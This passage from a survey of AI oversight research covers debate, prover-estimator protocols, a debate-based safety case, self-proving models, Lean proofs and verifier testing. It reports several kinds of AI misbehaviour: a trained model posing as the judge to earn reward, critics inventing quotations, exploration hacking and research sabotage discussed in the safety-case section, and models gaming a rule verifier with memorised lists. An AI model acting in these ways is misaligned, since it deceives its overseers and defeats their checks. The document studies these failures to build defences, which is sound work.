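Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, propose that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. In one set of tests, where the critic and judge used the same underlying model, the judge's score barely changed with its size or instructions under debate but varied with both under consultancy. The clearest advantage for debate was 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers say these tests are consistent with their hypothesis,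 but the skill gap between critic and judge was too small for a strong test.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and model judges on questions about which they already had opinions. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each judge chose a statement, read the exchange and chose again. The model judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

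| Judge | Set-up | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the exchange had no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. For Claude Sonnet 4, the 7.8-point drop under consultancy was significant and the 6.3-point drop under debate was not. But the drops were similar in size, and the judge's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two set-ups. The test therefore gives no good evidence that an opponent protected this judge.

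People who read debates improved their accuracy by 16 points. They had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the consultancy group had started at about 51, so some of the improvement may come from an unusually poor start. Their final accuracy was also far from high. The study still suggests that a debate can help people when there is no hidden text, provided it tells them things they did not know.

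The title is too general about models, since GPT-5.2 improved and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The researchers think the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. A judge that already knows the facts has little to learn from a debate, but a well-argued falsehood can still persuade it to abandon a right answer. Prior belief may matter too. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of a topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after debate, but rose from 11 to 21 per cent after consultancy. This looks like the belief bias that Irving and colleagues feared, although the judge may only have been following its instructions.

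### Training against a frozen judge

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

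In the version without an opponent, the judge voted on each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The reward rose while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. The judge's verdicts kept matching the right answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

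| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between approval alone and exact checking. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers consider the stability more important. A developer without labels would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so could not stop training then.

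In one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over ambiguous wording. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the critic wins that often, *a* in the approval formula falls towards zero along with *b*, and the model has little to gain from being right. The researchers think that a debater will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

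Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them, even though it was also given the solution. A program like the one in the reading experiments could have caught these inventions by comparing the quotations with the solution. Letting the first model rebut the critic made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique. The rebuttals were full of bold type, capitals and accusations.

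Another test compared recognizing a correct solution with convincing the judge that it is correct or incorrect. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on correctness labels, but it progressed slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Debate needs an honest side that can both find an error and explain it to this particular judge. A 150-word limit kept the critic from winning by length alone, but it also left less room to explain a subtle mistake, which matters more when the argument is too long for the judge to check.

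## Long arguments with a flaw no one can locate

When Alice overstated the number of primes between 1 and 16, Bob won the debate because he could count them himself and knew which half of the range to dispute. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest human debater can often put an honest one in this position, knowing that an argument is wrong but not where.

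### Knowing that a step is wrong, but not which one

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. One dishonest tactic was to use an ambiguous word early on and choose its meaning later. In response, they added *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued.

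Barnes and Christiano found no fix for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

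Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A fast test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but no known fast method finds them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors can split this into two subclaims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a famously hard problem, but the physics arguments did not depend on one.

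Suppose a wrong answer comes with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. Checking one random step finds the error 1 per cent of the time, so the judge would have to check 95 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

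The 37 per cent figure is too high for this argument, which does contain an error. But a dishonest debater can also claim that there is a mistake somewhere in 100 correct steps, and the same figure would then count against a right answer. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who claims it contains a mistake, and a step that turns out to be fine when she checks it.

An opponent therefore does little to improve the reward. If the judge accepts an argument whenever the step she checks is sound, she accepts every right answer and 99 per cent of the wrong ones. In the approval formula, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0.99, so an extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.01 percentage points. If she believes every opponent who claims there is a hidden mistake, *a* and *b* are both zero and accuracy has no effect on approval.

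Judges in the real debates faced similarly small differences. In honest arguments that the researchers had only partly written out, the largest disagreement over any final step was between about 100 and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They think many important decisions rest on neither kind. An expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience, without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

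### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make debaters write out every step in a form a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a judge can then settle the debate by checking very little. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

Suppose a task takes T steps to carry out in full, and some of those steps depend on a human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw.

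| Participant | Computation allowed |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | Roughly T × log T, little more than doing the task |
| Dishonest debater | Unlimited |
| Judge | Roughly the length of one human question × log T |
| People | A fixed number of judgements, however large T is |

In the simplest version, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If every question put to a human has a fixed answer, the honest debater always wins, whichever role it has. The 100-step trick fails because the honest opponent can check every step itself. This takes some work, but no step requires solving a problem as hard as factoring.

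People often disagree, so a second version lets human answers vary at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The model excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

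When the answers are random, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens this gap. The number of human judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to those judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. For a chain of T steps that must all be right, K is about T, so the debate would need more judgements than checking every step. Debate saves human effort only if K is much smaller than √T.

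The main limitation is that someone has to write the full argument. A model submitting a large program would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version of a computation can be too long for a model to produce, even when a version that only an AI could check is short. Debaters would then have to expand one branch at a time, as Alice and Bob did, which brings back the hidden-flaw problem.

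Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also leave open what happens when people give wrong answers to some questions. They use two debaters because the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover do not hold when a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for this kind of computation.

### Prover–estimator debate

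*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branch-by-branch search but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks the claim into parts, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, only has to give a reasonable probability that each part is true. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover states whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
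2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules draw one combination at random and work out whether it would make the claim true. On average, this tests whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its earlier one. If they differ in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover chose the wrong direction, it pays instead.
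5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim. At the bottom, a person judges a simple claim, and the payoff depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

Payoffs grow by a fixed factor, ρ, at each level down. Suppose the prover correctly claims that a lorry may cross a bridge. It gives two subclaims, both of which must hold: the lorry weighs less than 30 tonnes, and the bridge can carry 30. With ρ = 2, the opening reward has a weight of 1/4, the consistency check 1/2 and the human judgement 1. The table shows the prover's average payoff when it says "too low" whenever that is true and picks a subclaim with the largest error.

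| Estimator's probabilities | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, each subclaim 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Claim 0.6, each subclaim 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Claim 0.6, each subclaim 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims that imply a 40 per cent chance that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its doubt about the whole claim, but the human judgement then shows that the estimate was wrong. In the third row, it gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims and is penalised because they are inconsistent with its first estimate. Payoffs grow with depth, so the estimator always loses more when its error is revealed than it gained from the opening reward.

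The same rules defeat the false argument with one error in 100 steps. In a simplified version with all the steps on one level, the estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and assumes that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely. Each step then has a 99 per cent chance of being right, which is consistent with the conclusion being certainly false. The prover earns nothing at the opening or from the consistency check.

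The prover must then choose a step for a person to judge. If it says that 99 per cent is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so it averages zero. The estimator never has to find the wrong step. In ordinary debate, the prover would have won 99 times out of 100.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the completeness theorem, if a prover answers the question and every subclaim correctly, and its argument meets the stability condition described below, it earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. Here d is the number of times the claim is broken down. The theorem still holds if these conditions fail on a small share of questions.

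For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that limits the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. A prover that is right on 70 per cent of questions can therefore earn only about 70 per cent of the full amount. Such an estimator does not need to know the true answers. Its probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover cannot tell them from the truth, on average.

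Classical soundness limits the chance of accepting each false claim, whereas this limit applies to an average over questions. The estimator also depends on the prover, so the prover must commit first. In the 2021 prover–verifier game, the safe order was the reverse, with the verifier committing first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, at an equilibrium where the prover commits first, the prover answers nearly every question correctly, provided that almost all the questions have suitable arguments.

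The compute the estimator needs grows steeply with q, the number of subclaims at each level, because it has to consider every combination of them. The bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Long arguments therefore need many levels with few subclaims each, but every extra level shrinks the opening reward. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the full reward for a correct answer is 1/4,096.

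### Arguments that survive small errors

An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, no matter how the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support the drug. The claim fails only if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong. Overturning 100 of them at random gives each a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and makes the claim fail every time, so ρ is 4. Errors in 1 per cent of the studies could change the conclusion at most 4 per cent of the time. The example illustrates stability, but an estimator could not handle 600 subclaims at once.

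A 100-step proof is different because one wrong step breaks it. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 100. Suppose such a proof is correct but the rules assume ρ = 4. A dishonest estimator can give each step 99 per cent, the same probabilities that defeated the false argument. The honest prover can then show only that a correct step should have been given 100 per cent, which earns it 0.01 instead of the 1/16, or about 0.06, it should have earned. Setting ρ to 100 would remove the estimator's reason to lie, but the full payoff for a correct answer would then be only one ten-thousandth.

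The soundness result does not need stability, so unstable arguments reduce the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. A prover that knows both a stable and an unstable argument has a reason to choose the stable one. Mathematical proofs may often have no stable version, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

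The first version of the theorem had a mistake in its stability condition, which limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). The paper's last three authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision instead limits changes in the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### What a developer would still have to show

The theorems establish what good players can achieve but don't give a way to train them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure for building one, but nobody could run it because each step needs the true answers. They suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent. A high payoff against a weak opponent does not show that the prover is right.

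They also assume the human judgements at the bottom are correct. If people consistently misjudge some kind of simple claim, the prover and estimator will learn to predict the mistake, and the error can spread up into the answer.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would need. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for AI research. The system works in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours, sends out something like a research paper, and starts afresh. They worry mainly that it could sabotage the research with false results.

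The developer would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found a near-best way to play the debate game | Proof that efficient players exist, signs that training has levelled off | Evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| A system that plays this way is nearly always right | Proofs about the debate rules, tests of human judges | Evidence that arguments are stable and that people make few consistent mistakes |
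| It stays that way in use | Continued training on debates about its work | Works only if a few errors can do little damage |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Isolation, resets, extra debates on the final paper | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The gap in the first row comes from *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, it could withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Training would then appear to have levelled off although a better strategy was available. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training the estimator further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward falls, but they do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

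For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. The developer must show that this process would give correct answers and that debate gives nearly the same ones. They doubt that step-by-step arguments can establish everything a good researcher knows. A prover could also define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each looks true on its own. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it. They give no evidence for the claim that small errors leave the answers unchanged.

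Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Continued training can correct a system that makes occasional small mistakes, but it comes too late if a single mistake is disastrous. The sketch therefore does not cover high-stakes uses, although they hope to extend it.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover–estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used reading questions from QuALITY, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models in place of human judges. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, in line with the theory's recommendation.

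Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent even though it had the passage.

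Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn, and they argue that scale is not the only cause. Their evidence cannot establish this, because they tested only small models in short, shallow debates, and they acknowledge that limited computing power probably contributed. They also write in the abstract that their models learn to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

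The experiment also differed from the theoretical game in that the estimator trained directly on the commercial models' truth labels for the subclaims, instead of on the protocol's payoffs. This should have made its task easier, so its failure to improve suggests that small models have difficulty giving sensible probabilities for freely worded claims. But because the subclaims were incoherent, the prover never offered the kind of argument the theorems require.

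The researchers did not test whether the method resists obfuscated arguments. They propose first making the truth labels reliable, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims before it is used against a prover that learns. They would try long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws only after those steps.

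## Verifiers that carry out exact checks

Debate needs an opponent partly because nobody can check every step of a long argument. For some questions, a short program can check an answer exactly if the answer comes with the right evidence, so how persuasive it sounds makes no difference.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply such evidence. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier, replying to the verifier's questions if the proof takes more than one message. The verifier is a hand-written program that training never changes. It must be sound against every possible prover, accepting a wrong answer with probability at most δ.

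Their test case is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The model receives x₁ and x₂ and returns its answer y with two more whole numbers, z₁ and z₂. The verifier accepts if y divides both x₁ and x₂ and if y = z₁x₁ + z₂x₂. The top row of the table is Paradise's example transcript for 92 and 78, and the other rows show attempts to pass a wrong answer.

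| Answer y | z₁, z₂ | Does y divide 92 and 78? | Is y = 92z₁ + 78z₂? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11, 13 | Yes | Yes, −1,012 + 1,014 = 2 | Accepts |
| 4 | −22, 26 | No, 78 ÷ 4 = 19.5 | Yes, −2,024 + 2,028 = 4 | Rejects |
| 1 | −11, 13 | Yes | No, the sum is 2 | Rejects |

No other choice of z₁ and z₂ would make the answer 1 pass, because 92 and 78 are both even, which makes 92z₁ + 78z₂ even too. In general, any common divisor of x₁ and x₂ also divides z₁x₁ + z₂x₂. If y is positive and equals that sum, no common divisor can be larger than y, so if y is also a common divisor, it is the greatest. No wrong positive answer can pass, so δ is 0.

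Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the model. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to reproduce accepted transcripts from a program that can already prove the answers. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own transcripts, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This second method trains on approval alone, so it needs no recorded proofs, but the model must occasionally get a proof accepted at the start or it has nothing to learn from.

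"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" shows that transcript learning can reach any chosen failure rate ε, given a number of transcripts that grows with 1/ε². The proof assumes that the training objective is concave, meaning that it has no false peaks, which is not true of neural networks in general. Paradise notes that a similar guarantee for reinforcement learning is hard to prove.

The reported success rates come from transcript learning with small language models:

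| Training data | Answers that are right | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's method of repeated division. For 92 and 78, they are 14 = 92 − 78, 8 = 78 − 5 × 14, 6 = 14 − 8 and 2 = 8 − 6. Substituting each line into the next gives 2 = −11 × 92 + 13 × 78. Without these steps, the model often gave the right divisor but could not produce the two multipliers.

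### A floor under accuracy

Suppose the verifier accepts the model's answers on a share 1 − ε of questions. Accepted wrong answers make up at most a share δ of all questions, so the model must be right on at least a share 1 − δ − ε. In the approval formula, *b* cannot exceed δ, so *p*, the share of right answers, is at least approval minus δ.

This makes approval a safe reward even when it does not track accuracy closely. In the table, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 98.6 per cent, as the model learned to write proofs. But when δ is 0 and the verifier accepts 96.7 per cent of answers, at least 96.7 per cent must be right, a guarantee that the digit verifier described earlier did not give.

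The guarantee also helps a user who has only one question. They can rely on an accepted proof and treat a rejected one as a warning.

The difficulty is writing the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that self-proving models rely on hand-made verifiers, so they work only where someone already knows what a checkable proof looks like. So far, each new verifier has also needed its own trained model. Paradise says that developers soon adopted a version of verifier feedback called RLVR, the method used in the digit experiment, but that the verifiers "have rarely been provably sound".

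### Proof assistants

Lean, a *proof assistant*, applies the same design to a large part of mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If the kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, a false theorem cannot pass, whoever wrote the proof. The language-model judges that marked university-level proofs could not guarantee this.

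OpenAI's work on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, shows what a formal check adds. The company ran an internal model on the problems in February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that correctness on these problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts responded, OpenAI said at least five of the attempts were probably right. One attempt the company had been confident in turned out to be wrong, and several others were still under review.

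In August, OpenAI published ten new mathematical results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs that anyone can check by machine. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and said that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

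A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not that it is new. For example, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used existing ideas from the literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

In June, an international group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. According to the summary in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the risks it lists include proofs that look convincing but contain an almost invisible error, and results that do not credit the human work behind them. Formal checking addresses the first risk but not the second.

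### A proof of the wrong statement

The kernel also cannot check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose a model has to prove that there are infinitely many primes. One correct formal version is "for every prime *q* there is a prime *p* with *p* > *q*". If someone writes ≥ instead of >, the statement becomes trivial, because *p* can be *q*. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the proof would not show that there are infinitely many primes.

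Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees in the same way. Checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim, and checking a quotation against its source does not show that the source is right. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, though it can be hard when the definitions are long.

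In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) measured how often models exploit this kind of gap. Their tasks describe a set of trains, including details such as the colour of each car, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it predicts every label correctly.

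Some models instead listed individual trains with their labels. Others wrote such a list as a rule, so that it looked more like a real solution. These outputs meet the verifier's criterion perfectly but give no information about any other train. The verifier is exact for the claim "this output labels these trains correctly", but the task asked for a general rule.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other features, and ran the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an output as a *shortcut* if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results, where "effort" is how much computation a model could use before answering.

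| Model | Hardest 250 tasks: solved with a real rule | Hardest 250 tasks: shortcuts | All 1,000 tasks: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

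The original verifier would have counted about 77 per cent of the hardest tasks as solved by GPT-5 nano, instead of 3 per cent. Across all models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks and 40 from the easier half. GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions as well as more shortcuts at higher effort, so the extra computation did not go only into gaming the check.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training on verifiers' rewards, since no model without such training produced any. The comparison between models supports this only partly, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two open models with this training, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, did produce some.

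Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the trains. For the model rewarded by the original verifier, scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the model rewarded by the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each verifier, on one type of task.

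The renaming verifier fixes the flaw the researchers had found, but it does not ensure that a rule is general. An output that described every eastbound train by its full set of features would pass and might then fail on a new train. The task requires a minimal rule, which a verifier would have to test for separately.

### Asking the same verifier again

Most questions have no program that can check the answer, so a person or a language model has to act as verifier. Interactive proofs suggest that questioning the prover several times can make up for an unreliable verifier. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) states the classical result that if a false claim passes each round with probability at most *q*, it passes all T rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ. With *q* = 0.5 and T = 10, this bound is about 0.1 per cent.

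The calculation assumes that each round is an independent chance to catch the error. Freivalds' check meets this assumption because each run draws a new random vector, but a reader who does not know a particular fact will miss the same error every time. Suppose a fifth of wrong answers contain an error that the verifier can never detect, and it misses each of the other wrong answers with a probability of 37.5 per cent per round. In a single round, it misses half of all wrong answers, the same as a verifier with *q* = 0.5.

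| Rounds | Wrong answers accepted, fresh chance each round | Wrong answers accepted, one fifth invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Measuring the verifier on one round cannot distinguish these two cases, and further questioning never brings the error rate in the second case below 20 per cent. Training on approval makes that rate worse, because it steers the model towards errors the verifier cannot detect.

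Zhang and colleagues require that a false claim have a probability of at most *q* of passing the prescribed check in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This condition replaces independence and can hold without it. The verifier with the blind spot breaks the condition, because the wrong answers that survive several rounds are mostly those it cannot catch. The organiser's random check of one timetable requirement satisfies the condition.

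They also allow for human mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person rejects at the first failed check and accepts only when enough checks have passed to bring the product of these bounds below a chosen error. For Freivalds' check, *q* is ½. If *c* is 0.9, the bound for each round is 0.55, and the product after six passed checks is 2.8 per cent.

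Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected through human error. With six checks, a correct product is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, chance of acceptance, even if the model's replies are always adequate. This guarantee depends on the model's replies being adequate, but the guarantee against false claims holds whatever the replies are.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a matrix product that take the same total effort. They want to accept a false product at most 5 per cent of the time and a true one at least 90 per cent of the time.

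| Review | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, but this result depends on figures the researchers assumed. These figures imply that a person does each small check correctly about 99 per cent of the time. With half the assumed mental load, the direct multiplication also meets both targets. No people took part, so the reliability of real reviewers is unknown. The value of *c* must also hold when the model's replies are accurate but laid out to make checking harder.

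For a conference timetable with 100 requirements, the method is impractical. With *c* at 0.9 and one random requirement per round, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the error below 5 per cent, whereas going through the whole list twice would take 200. She can also follow up on suspicious replies, as long as she reserves a fixed share of her questions for random draws. Only the random draws count towards the guarantee, so she then needs even more rounds.

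### Frozen language models as verifiers

Sedoc and colleagues use the question-and-answer format with language models but do not claim any such guarantee. Their goal is *selective prediction*, in which a system reports only the answers it has reason to trust. A prover model gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. A verifier model accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to twelve rounds. The system reports an answer if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

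They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the same project's records how often each verifier accepted right and wrong first answers. These rates are *a* and *b* in the approval formula.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
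|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |

On GPQA, the verdicts were very informative. With the GPT pair, 97.6 per cent of the reported answers were right, compared with 62.8 per cent of the withheld ones. The figures for the Claude pair are less certain. Sedoc and colleagues report 84.2 per cent accuracy on the 77 per cent of questions that passed, while Zhang and colleagues report 93.5 per cent on a smaller group of 108 questions.

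On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but training on these verdicts would not reward a model for becoming more accurate. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenges claims that are partly familiar to it and accepts those it cannot assess at all. If so, it would miss errors on many of the hardest questions, where users most need the check.

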